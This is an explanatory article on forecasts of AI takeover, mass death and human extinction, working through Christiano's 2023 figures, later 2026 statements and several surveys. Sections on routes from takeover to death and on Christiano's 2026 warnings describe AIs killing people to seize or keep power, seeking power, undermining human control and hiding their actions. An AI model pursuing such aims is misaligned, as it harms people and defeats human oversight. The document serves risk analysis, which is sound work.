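# AI takeover, mass death and human extinction as separate probabilities

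## What takeover, mass death and extinction mean in AI forecasts

Researchers who forecast catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) usually estimate the chance of one of three events: AI systems take control of the world from people, most people die, or everyone dies. A few forecasters publish a separate probability for each event. Many more give a single figure, informally called p(doom), without saying which event it covers.

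The practice reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), collected some of the figures then in circulation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. These figures don't show which of the two is more worried, because Amodei's also covers bad outcomes other than extinction, including some in which many people survive.

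### Misaligned AI, superintelligence and takeover

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. Mild misalignment can be harmless. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Takeover forecasts concern much worse misalignment, in which an AI gives far too little weight to the harm of people losing power.

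Most of these forecasts also assume superintelligence, which *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, uses a looser test. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he spoke of systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

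In an AI takeover, AIs that do not share human aims gain effectively all power over the world, other than through deals they honour. The condition about deals comes from Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If people sold AIs control of the world's ports and the AIs kept to the terms, for example, that would not be a takeover. In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano said that in a takeover AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and a US president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

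Neither definition specifies whether people survive. Christiano has long distinguished dying from having a bad future. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after the transition, and said that a takeover would end human self-determination "even if we don't die".

Government-backed documents more often use the term "loss of control". In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it covers general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is broader than takeover, because a system that nobody can switch off might still govern very little. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the same definition and notes that even irreversible loss of control will not always end in extinction.

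Disempowerment is wider still. It means people lose control over the future, whether or not they die and whether or not anyone seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a coup or any plotting by AIs. Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and states come to depend on taxes from AI profits, which gives them less reason to listen to citizens. In the milder version, people stay prosperous on dividends or a basic income while most economic activity serves purposes no human chose. In the harsher one, AIs outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could go as far as extinction.

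### Mass death, extinction and existential catastrophe

Mass death means that more than half of all people alive at the time die. A pandemic that killed five billion of the world's eight billion people would qualify, even though three billion would survive.

Other writers use different thresholds. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. *Extinction of the human species* cites an older proposal that 10 million deaths are enough for a "global catastrophe". That is about one person in 800, so a probability for that threshold is almost useless for estimating the chance that half of humanity dies.

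Extinction means that no humans remain alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this definition strictly. A catastrophe that kills billions does not count as extinction, and one that leaves a few survivors unable to have children does not count until the last of them dies. Because people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, an argument for extinction needs a mechanism that also kills the survivors. Heating the planet's whole surface until it could not support human life anywhere, even in bunkers, would do this, but wrecking the world economy would not.

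Uploads, digital copies of people's brains that could be stored or run on a computer, complicate the definitions of death and extinction. If AIs scanned every living person, ran the copies, and let the bodies die, humanity would be extinct on a biological definition. Greenblatt counts people as alive if they are content, on reflection, to have become uploads, so on his definition the same event might involve no deaths.

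Existential catastrophe, a more philosophical category, is the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his definition of an existential risk as one that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone works poorly. That definition excludes a totalitarian regime that rules the world for ever, and a collapse after which technological civilisation never returns. It also includes too much, because humanity must die out eventually, and because intelligent, sentient successors with good lives might carry on most of what mattered. One of her suggestions is to count any event about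 as bad as premature human extinction, or worse.

Cases in which people survive comfortably are hard to classify. For example, AIs might leave people the Solar System and keep the billions of other galaxies within reach. Commenters on *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* disagreed about this case. Some said it clearly meets Bostrom's definition, since nearly all the potential is lost. Another thought it absurd to put the loss of galaxies nobody owns in the same class as the violent death of everyone alive. Another pointed out that the AIs would themselves be intelligent life from Earth, so the answer depends on what they do with the galaxies.

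### Which outcomes can occur together

Takeover concerns who holds power, while mass death and extinction concern how many people survive. A takeover could happen without mass death or extinction, and either of those could happen without a takeover.

| | Most people live | Most people die, some survive | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | AIs run the world and leave people their towns and farms | AIs release a pathogen to break resistance, then leave the survivors alone | AI-run industry makes Earth unlivable |
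| **No takeover** | People stay in charge | States fight a war with AI-designed weapons | A weapon of that kind reaches everyone |

Extinction always includes mass death, but this is the only case in the table where one outcome implies another. A takeover can leave everyone alive, and AI can contribute to billions of deaths while people remain in control. Existential catastrophe doesn't correspond to any single column either. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a large and healthy population could be permanently disempowered, and that the survivors of an enormous die-off might still rebuild.

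### The probability of death

Because a takeover either happens or does not, the chance of mass death splits into two parts:

P(death) = P(takeover) × P(death given takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(death given no takeover)

"Death given takeover" is a conditional probability, the chance that the deaths occur if a takeover has happened. The formula is a rule of arithmetic and holds whatever the causes are, as long as every term uses the same period and the same cut-off for death.

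Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AI takeover this century (the numbers here are chosen only for easy arithmetic). She thinks mass death is 40% likely if takeover happens and 5% likely if it does not, so her probability of mass death is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 15.5%. If she puts extinction at 10% given takeover and 0.1% without it, the same formula gives about 3.1%. Her p(doom) could therefore be 30%, 15.5% or about 3.1%, depending on whether "doom" means takeover, mass death or extinction.

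The split also shows which belief changed the total. If a new argument persuaded her that mass death was 80% likely if AI took over, her figure for mass death would rise to 27.5%, while her figure for takeover would stay at 30%. Evidence that AI is harder to control than she had thought would raise her takeover figure first.

Two details can make comparisons between forecasters misleading. First, if a misaligned AI kills billions of people in a failed takeover attempt and no later attempt succeeds, those deaths belong in the "no takeover" branch, even though an AI caused them. Second, some authors estimate the expected share of people who die, averaged over all possible outcomes, rather than the probability of mass death. If a takeover were certain to kill exactly 40% of people, the expected share would be 40%, but the probability of mass death, with a cut-off of half the population, would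 be zero.

### How one p(doom) can hide two forecasts

*Taboo P(doom)*, by Nathan Barnard, describes two people who have the same p(doom) but expect different outcomes. One expects AIs to take humans apart for their atoms, and the other expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everyone may live well. In an invented example, Ana and Boris both give a p(doom) of 30%, by which they mean the probability of AI takeover. Ana thinks a takeover would have a 95% chance of killing everyone, while Boris puts that chance at 2%. Ana's probability of extinction through takeover is therefore 28.5%, and Boris's is 0.6%.

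People can also give different figures for p(doom) while agreeing about how likely each event is. Suppose Carla says her p(doom) is 60% and Deniz says his is 3%. Both believe that takeover is 60% likely and that extinction would follow in one case out of twenty, but Carla uses "doom" to mean takeover and Deniz uses it to mean extinction.

People use these terms loosely. In a small forum poll, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is too small and self-selected to establish what the word means, but the poll does show that a speaker who includes disempowerment cannot rely on being understood. Careful surveys have also combined the outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before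 and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question for an audience at Harvard. The answers don't show how much of that probability is for death. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, reports that Christiano gives perhaps a 20% probability that within a year misaligned AI stops people from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage. That figure doesn't separate death from the other outcomes either.

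The meaning of p(doom) also varies with the time frame and conditions assumed. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), lists among its possible meanings the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence. A person who thinks superintelligence is a century away could put the first chance near zero and the last near one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, objects in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* that a useful probability would also depend on what people do about the danger.

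### Three routes from takeover to death

Once AIs hold power, why would anyone die? Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes divide the possible causes into three.

AIs may kill people to gain power or to keep it. An AI could use a pandemic to disable the armies and governments that stand in its way, and if its control was still weak, it might keep killing people afterwards because the survivors could threaten it. Greenblatt also includes in this category the deaths from failed takeover attempts that come before a successful one.

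Industrial expansion by AIs could kill people even if the AIs did not intend to. They might build computers, power stations or spacecraft so fast that the waste heat boils the oceans, or they might consume the biosphere for energy and raw material. People would die unless the AIs had some reason to use resources to keep them alive.

The remaining possibility is that AIs actively want to harm people. Training data contains a great deal about humans, and a system could come out of training with strange preferences about what humans should be like. Acting on those preferences could count as killing under Greenblatt's definition, which treats a person as dead if an AI has rewired them, without informed consent, into someone with wildly different wants.

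## Paul Christiano's separate numbers for takeover and death

In April 2023 Paul Christiano published eight probabilities for what might go wrong once people build very powerful AI. He gave separate figures for takeover, mass death and lasting damage to humanity's future, and broke each one into parts. He didn't state how likely most people are to die if AIs take over, but readers can estimate it from these parts.

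Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and later ran the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models, according to Filan (2021). He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute before joining OpenAI's board, according to Patel.

He wrote the list because people had misread him. Shortly before, on the Bankless podcast, he had said there was "something like" a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that left many or most people dead. He had also said that the chance of "doom" soon after AI reached human level might be 50/50. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put the 50% in its headline and quoted the 10–20% lower down, without explaining how the two estimates were consistent. A reader could easily have concluded that Christiano thought humanity had an even chance of dying out.

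### The April 2023 figures

Besides separating death from a bad future, Christiano distinguished deaths caused by AI from deaths that come soon after AI arrives. AI could speed up technological change so much that something else, such as a new kind of war, kills people a few years later. He wouldn't call those deaths "from AI", though he doubted that the distinction would comfort anyone.

Christiano did not count it as takeover if the AIs in charge shared people's values or cared a lot about helping them. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

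| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AIs that humans build; 7% by later AIs |
| Most people dead within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of takeover; 9% for other reasons |
| Future irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without takeover; 15% other damage |

The 7% is for cases where the AIs that people build do not take over but build smarter AIs, and a takeover happens later. The 9% is for mass death without takeover, and his examples were more destructive war and terrorism. The last 15% is for futures that people ruin in some other way while technology is changing very fast, by driving themselves crazy, setting up a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments they can't undo.

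The "10–20%" from the podcast is close to Christiano's figures for takeover in this list, and the "50/50" is close to his 46% for a damaged future. More than half of that 46% comes from outcomes that don't involve takeover.

### How often takeover kills most people

The three rows of the table overlap, so adding 22%, 20% and 46% would count some outcomes two or three times. Sorting the same figures by who holds power and who survives removes the overlap:

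| | Most people die | Most people live |
|---|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | 11% | 11% |
| **No takeover** | 9% | 69% (15% with the future damaged in some other way, 54% without) |

Christiano gives a 22% probability to takeover and an 11% probability to a takeover in which most people die, so the implied probability of mass death given takeover is one half. He gives 9% to mass death without a takeover. Since the probability of no takeover is 78%, the implied probability of mass death in that case is about 12%. On these figures, mass death is roughly four times as likely with a takeover as without one, but takeover accounts for only slightly more than half of the total risk of mass death.

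Christiano's figures imply a further 26% chance (46 − 20) that the future is irreversibly damaged but most people are alive. That is larger than the 20% chance he gives to mass death. Reading his 46% as the chance of dying would more than double his estimate.

He explained this pattern by saying that the world is reasonably robust against extinction but much less so against takeover and other failures, because no outer feedback loop corrects those. He also thought that people's survival depends mainly on whether AIs care about them a little, and he found it plausible for several reasons that they would.

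Christiano had thought carefully about takeover but much less about what follows it, and he had not worked very hard on the one-half figure. A world run by AIs that don't care much about humans seemed bad to him whether or not people survived. He thought it mattered whether the chance of everyone literally dying was 10%, 50% or 90%, but the answer therefore made little difference to his own priorities.

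### What "most people die" covers

In the comments under the list, readers asked what the death figures meant. Christiano replied that by "most" he meant more than 50% of humans, and that his probability of that many being killed was fairly close to the fraction of humanity he expected to be killed on average.

The second remark is compatible with forecasts in which some people die and others survive. A 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance that nobody does would give an expected share of 20%, but so would a less extreme forecast. Suppose that three-quarters of people die on average in the worst 20% of cases, and about 6% do in the other 80%. The expected share is then 0.20 × 75% + 0.80 × 6%, again about 20%, and none of these cases need involve extinction.

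The list contains no separate probability of extinction. In the breakdown of the 46%, Christiano called the 9% an "additional extinction probability", although a few lines earlier he had defined it as the chance that most people die for reasons other than takeover. He later said that he had been imprecise and had assumed that the probabilities of extinction and of most people dying were very similar. He thought this was "kind of close to true" but wasn't sure exactly what his view was.

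This affects the total for damaged futures. A war that killed 60% of humanity would count as mass death, but it might not damage the future irreversibly if the survivors rebuilt. If 3 of the 9 points came from such wars, the 46% would fall to 43%. The 26% for damaged futures in which most people live would stay the same, because it combines the 11% for takeovers that most people survive with the 15% for other damage.

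One commenter tried to derive an extinction figure from Christiano's numbers. Those numbers imply that most people die in at most 43% of damaged futures (20 of 46 percentage points). The commenter guessed that everyone dies in fewer than 70% of the cases where most people die, which would put extinction below about 30% of damaged futures.

### Ten years, and what happens afterwards

The death figures cover only the ten years after powerful AI arrives, while the takeover figure in the original list has no time limit. A commenter pointed out that dividing 11 by 22 therefore compares deaths within ten years with takeovers at any time. If Christiano thought there was a further 3% chance of a takeover that killed most people after those ten years, his probability of mass death given takeover would be 14 out of 22, or 64%.

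Christiano had told another reader that almost all of his takeover probability fell within ten years of powerful AI, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two periods. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because AIs could take over in year eight and people could die in year fifteen. One half is best read as his estimate for the first decade and a minimum for the longer run.

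The remaining 54%, in which nothing has irreversibly damaged the future within ten years, can also include bad outcomes. One commenter gave the example of a dictator kept in power by AI, whose rule lasts a thousand years and then ends. This would not irreversibly damage the future, but it would be bad for the people living under the dictator.

Christiano said that a takeover "may not even be an objectively terrible future", but he still counted his full 22% probability of takeover toward the probability of irreversible damage. He did so because humanity would have given up control over its destiny, which he thought was pretty bad on average.

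### How firm the numbers are

Christiano told readers to treat the figures as having 0.5 significant figures, which is less than the one significant figure needed to tell 20% from 30%. He added that he gave different numbers on different days, usually without having learned anything new. He might put the same belief at 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

If the implied one half is as loose as that, it could be from a third to two-thirds. The commenter's corrected figure of 64% falls inside that range, so the mismatch in time limits matters less than the vagueness of the inputs. Christiano also said that only the 15% for takeover by human-built AIs was even related to his day job. He didn't recommend deferring to that number, and he "definitely" didn't recommend deferring to the others.

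Christiano's estimates take into account efforts to prevent disaster. When a commenter argued that catastrophe was more than 95% likely if governance failed, Christiano replied that he would put the chance of takeover by human-built AIs at about 50% with no effort to avoid it, and 15% with realistic efforts. If nobody ever made an effort, he thought takeover would become 80–90% likely in the long run, provided nothing else went wrong first. He doubted that the hypothetical was fully coherent, because it is hard to say what "no effort" would exclude. For example, firms might solve much of the problem just to make a good product.

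The gap between 15% and 50% shows how much of his estimate depended on what people do. Much of the rest reflected his uncertainty about how hard the technical problem is. He did not know whether AIs would learn to behave well only to deceive people, or whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would stay honest on hard ones. He said someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities. That would raise the probability of takeover from 22% to 44%. If half of takeovers still killed most people, the probability of most people dying because of a takeover would rise from 11% to 22%.

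### His warnings in 2026

Christiano's newer figures cover much shorter periods, and they all concern loss of control or takeover. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), he estimated the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

He gave two main reasons. AI systems might soon do all AI research, and within six months the field could then make more algorithmic progress than it had in nearly a decade. Developers also train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they had done. If people permanently lost control of superintelligence, he wrote, "most people could die", but he did not say how likely that was.

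By November he was speaking more urgently. In the first of three Toronto lectures he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, also quotes him as seeing meaningful risks within six to 12 months. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, reported him as saying that a takeover in those three years would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly as they could. That is similar to the 50% he gave in 2023 for a world that makes no effort to avoid takeover, although the 2023 figure had no deadline.

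A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel that the risk of takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reduced the first remark to a single number. Comparing that number with the 4% from September makes it look as though his estimate more than doubled in two months.

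The change may have been smaller. Christiano was choosing between two orders of magnitude, 1% and 10%, and 4% is already closer to 10% as a ratio, because 10% is 2.5 times 4% while 4% is four times 1%. But he did have new evidence. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month.

Neither the September statement nor Field and Dellinger's accounts of the lectures contain a new probability of mass death or extinction. The closest thing to one is Christiano's remark to his audience that, for most people in the room, the most likely reason they would die was an AI accident. Gibbs (2026) used the remark for her headline, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

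This can be true even if the probability is below 50%, because it only requires AI to be more likely than any other single cause. If a listener has a 25% chance of dying in an AI accident, a 20% chance each of dying of heart disease and cancer, and a 35% chance of dying of one of many rarer causes, an AI accident is her most likely cause of death, although she has a 75% chance of dying of something else. The remark also leaves open whether the accident would involve a takeover. Wells nevertheless summarised the lecture in a subtitle as a warning that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had said only that many deaths were reasonably likely if AIs took over.

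Wilkins misattributed the 20% "dead or enslaved" estimate to Christiano. Wilkins cited Dellinger's article for the lecture, but Dellinger attributes those words to Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, who had posted them online.

Christiano's 2023 estimates implied that half of AI takeovers would kill most people. If the newer estimate of 15% over three years refers to takeover, applying the same ratio gives a 7.5% chance of a takeover in that period that goes on to kill most people. Christiano has not endorsed this calculation, and the ratio may no longer fit his views. It was an average over all the takeovers he had in mind in 2023, including those by later generations of AI. AIs that seized power within three years, after training that rewarded them for high scores, might care more or less about people than that average implies.

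## What other forecasters and surveys report

Besides Christiano, only a few forecasters have published enough numbers to calculate how likely they think people are to die if AIs take over. Their probabilities of extinction given takeover range from about 10% to near certainty. Most other figures, including those from the largest surveys, can't be used for this calculation because they cover extinction alone or combine it with other outcomes.

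### Forecasters who separate takeover from death

One commenter replied to Christiano's 2023 list with a forecast of whether researchers would solve alignment before AIs took over the world. Solving alignment means learning to make AI pursue the aims its developers intend. The commenter thought alignment would come first in 60% of cases and takeover in 40%. The forecast also included a 10% chance that people would cause an existential catastrophe by misusing AI, and a 33% chance of futures that fit none of these categories.

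The commenter's totals follow if the other estimates apply to the remaining 67%. The probability of misuse is then 0.67 × 0.10, or about 7%, and the probability of takeover is 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40, or 24%. Together they give a 31% probability of doom. The probability of a good outcome is 36%.

The commenter expected many humans to live "pretty reasonable lives" in about half of takeovers, and therefore put the probability of everyone dying at 15–20%. The "about half" estimate implies that at most about half of takeovers would kill everyone, because some people might survive in terrible conditions in the other half. Dividing 15–20% by the 24% probability of takeover gives a higher share, 63–83%, but this is a worse guide because the 15–20% seems to include deaths from misuse, which should be counted separately from takeover.

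These numbers are close to Christiano's but only weakly support his. The commenter was replying to his list and thought the similarity mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are.

Peter Wildeford, then co-chief executive of the research group Rethink Priorities, was far less worried about takeover. In 2023 he divided the possible states of the world at the end of 2100 into seven categories. He gave 9% to a world controlled by a rogue AI and 1% to a world in which a rogue AI had killed everyone. The seven categories add up to 100%, so these two don't overlap, and his total for takeover is about 10%, with everyone dead in a tenth of those cases. Because the categories describe the world only at the end of 2100, a takeover in 2095 that killed the last human in 2110 would count toward the 9%.

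Another forum commenter, discussing Yudkowsky's arguments, thought takeover was 95% likely if anyone built superintelligence soon, but gave only a 10–30% chance that a takeover would kill everyone. This commenter's takeover estimate differs widely from Wildeford's, partly because Wildeford's includes worlds where nobody builds such an AI, but the two nearly agree on what happens after a takeover.

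In a 2026 forum comment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt's estimates in the Redwood Research notes that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and have a 25% chance of causing extinction. Combining these figures gives an expected death toll from takeover of 17.5% of humanity and about a 9% chance of extinction. The 9% covers a much longer period than the 35%, because Greenblatt expected most deaths within a few years of takeover but allowed 300 years for the last people to die.

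In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, gives a 20% chance that the first AIs people can no longer stop from eliminating humanity will want to do so. He would raise this to 50% if companies did only as much safety work as normal commercial incentives encouraged. If the AIs don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. That adds 0.80 × 0.30, or 24%, for a total of 44%.

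Only some of the 24% is takeover, because it also covers regimes with abhorrent values and disasters such as nuclear war. If AIs that want to eliminate humanity always succeed, Alexander's numbers are compatible with anywhere from 45% to 100% of takeovers ending in extinction. The lower figure (20 out of 44) assumes that the whole 24% consists of takeovers that people survive, and the upper figure assumes that none of it does.

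### Forecasters who expect takeover to kill nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, disagreed with Greenblatt in 2026 about how deaths would be distributed. He expected superintelligence to kill either very few people or almost everyone:

- 29% for extinction, or for a tiny fraction of humans surviving in zoo-like conditions
- 8% for a death toll between 1% and 99% of humanity
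- 63% for a death toll below 1%

Levin wrote that this implied about 89% expected deaths given takeover, but he didn't give a probability of takeover. His result follows if takeover happens in exactly the cases where more than 1% of people die, which have a total probability of 29% + 8% = 37%. If we count the tiny remnant as zero and assume the middle group of outcomes kills half of humanity on average, the expected share of people killed is 29% + 4% = 33%, and dividing that by 37% gives about 89%.

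The result depends heavily on the assumption that almost every takeover kills at least 1% of people. Adding 13 percentage points for takeovers that kill almost no one would raise the probability of takeover to 50% and lower expected deaths given takeover to about 66%. The average for the middle group matters less, since lowering it from 50% to 10% would reduce Levin's result only to about 80%.

Levin compared takeover to airliner accidents to explain why intermediate death tolls have so little probability. By his account, about half of the accidents that kill anyone kill everyone aboard, because only a narrow range of speeds and impact angles would kill around half of the passengers. Similarly, he thought few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would lead it to kill about half of humanity. The analogy gives some reason to expect few intermediate death tolls, but the 89% depends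 on bloodless takeovers being rare, and the analogy gives no reason to think they are.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further, arguing in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost certainly cause human extinction. They don't need separate numbers for takeover and death. If superintelligence leads to extinction through takeover at least 95% of the time, then it must lead to takeover at least that often, and at least 95% of takeovers must kill everyone.

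A low probability of extinction is much less informative, because a forecaster who gives extinction 10% might think that takeover is 10% likely and would certainly kill everyone, or that takeover is certain and has a 10% chance of killing everyone.

### Recent figures for extinction alone

Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, but he gave no probability of takeover in his September 2026 post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, he described the risk from existing models as "low", so his estimate mainly concerns future systems.

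If extinction could come only through takeover, Hubinger's probability of takeover would also have to exceed 10%. Combining his figure with Shlegeris's 35% for takeover in ten years would mean that at least 29% of takeovers kill everyone within that time. This mixes two people's beliefs, so it isn't an estimate of Hubinger's view, but it shows that he could hold his view on extinction and still expect humanity to survive most takeovers.

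Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising increasingly capable AI systems, backed the warning but in broader terms. Axios quotes him as saying developers believe AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". He gave no probability, and his phrase could include a takeover that everyone survives.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, according to Axios. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor reported. Neither report gives a separate figure for takeover.

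According to a commenter on Christiano's list, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12% and at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050. The commenter calculated that extinction by 2050 made up at least three-quarters of Buterin's p(doom). It made up only 17% of the commenter's own, which was 60%, with a 10% chance of extinction by 2050.

Part of the difference may come from the deadline. If powerful AI arrives in 2045 and kills everyone in 2054, that counts as doom but not as extinction by 2050. The ratios also describe extinction given doom, which may include disasters other than takeover.

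### Surveys that combine extinction with disempowerment

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest survey of researchers on this subject, collecting forecasts from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the results, gives three versions of the survey's question about extinction or severe disempowerment. No participant saw more than one version.

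| Cause and time limit in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Each version of the question combines the two outcomes, so these answers can't be converted into a probability of death given takeover. The paper still presents the answers under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

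The question about losing control is the closest to a question about takeover, but it covers only the chance that inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment. Respondents didn't estimate how likely humans are to lose control, or what would happen to people afterwards. The median answer was also higher than the median for AI advances in general causing either outcome, which is odd because inability to control AI is only one way that could happen. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the same pattern appeared in the 2022 survey. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

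AI Impacts also asked participants to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Extinction is only an example of that category, so these figures don't isolate the probability of mass death or extinction either. The group ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon.

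Other surveys have reused the combined question with very different groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5% at the Harvard event before the discussion, about three times the researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had changed the question to be about "unimpeded" AI development, so the gap doesn't show that opinion had shifted that far since 2023.

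In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on existential risks, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

Their comments show that they weren't all forecasting the same event. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans like those alive today no longer existed. A third found disempowerment hard to define because most people already have limited control over their lives.

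### The December 2025 forum polls

The small polls on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025 asked separately about the probability of mass loss of life given artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and the probability of disempowerment without mass loss of life. The median answer to both was 15%, as was the median p(doom). Twelve people answered the question about mass loss of life, and some other questions had only five to seven answers.

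If every mass death came from a takeover, and every case of disempowerment was a takeover, the two medians would suggest that half of takeovers cause mass death. The polls don't establish either condition. One of their scenarios was a catastrophe that kills 10% of people without AI taking control, and gradual disempowerment might not involve a takeover.

There is also a statistical problem, because dividing medians doesn't give the median person's belief. Suppose three people answer as follows:

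| | Mass death | Disempowerment without mass death | Share involving mass death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1% | 15% | 6% |
| Person B | 15% | 60% | 20% |
| Person C | 40% | 2% | 95% |

The median is 15% for both outcomes, as in the polls, which suggests a share of 50%. But the median of the three people's own shares is 20%. To estimate the probability of death given takeover from a survey, researchers would have to calculate it for each respondent before taking a median, or ask for it directly.

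### Surveys that ask about deaths without asking about takeover

The Forecasting Research Institute has usually asked how many people will die rather than who will hold power. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament it held from June to October 2022. Subject experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, made separate forecasts for extinction and for catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within five years.

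*Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, from Digital Watch, reports AI experts' median forecasts for the end of the century as 12% for an AI-caused catastrophe and 3% for AI-caused extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.1% and 0.38%. Dividing extinction by catastrophe gives 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The experts' estimate for catastrophe was almost six times the superforecasters', but the two groups seem to have been much closer on whether a catastrophe would kill everyone. These ratios are rough because they divide one median by another. They also leave out takeovers that kill few people, because they start from mass deaths rather than takeover.

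In a later project, the institute asked 22 forecasters who disagreed about AI to investigate why. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The institute also asked about a 50% fall in population and a large fall in human well-being, partly because some participants wanted to discuss takeover, but neither question measures who holds power.

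In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again surveyed its expert panel about the same 10% death toll, this time under different speeds of AI progress. If progress by 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, the median expert gives AI a 2% chance of directly causing such a catastrophe by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks, the chance is 10%. This probability of mass death is conditional on rapid progress rather than on takeover, and AI could progress rapidly without taking over.

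For another comparison, the institute calculated the share of catastrophic risk that each expert attributed to AI, then took the median of those shares, which is the method the forum polls would have needed. The median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. If the institute also asked the experts about takeover, it could calculate the probability of death given takeover in the same way.

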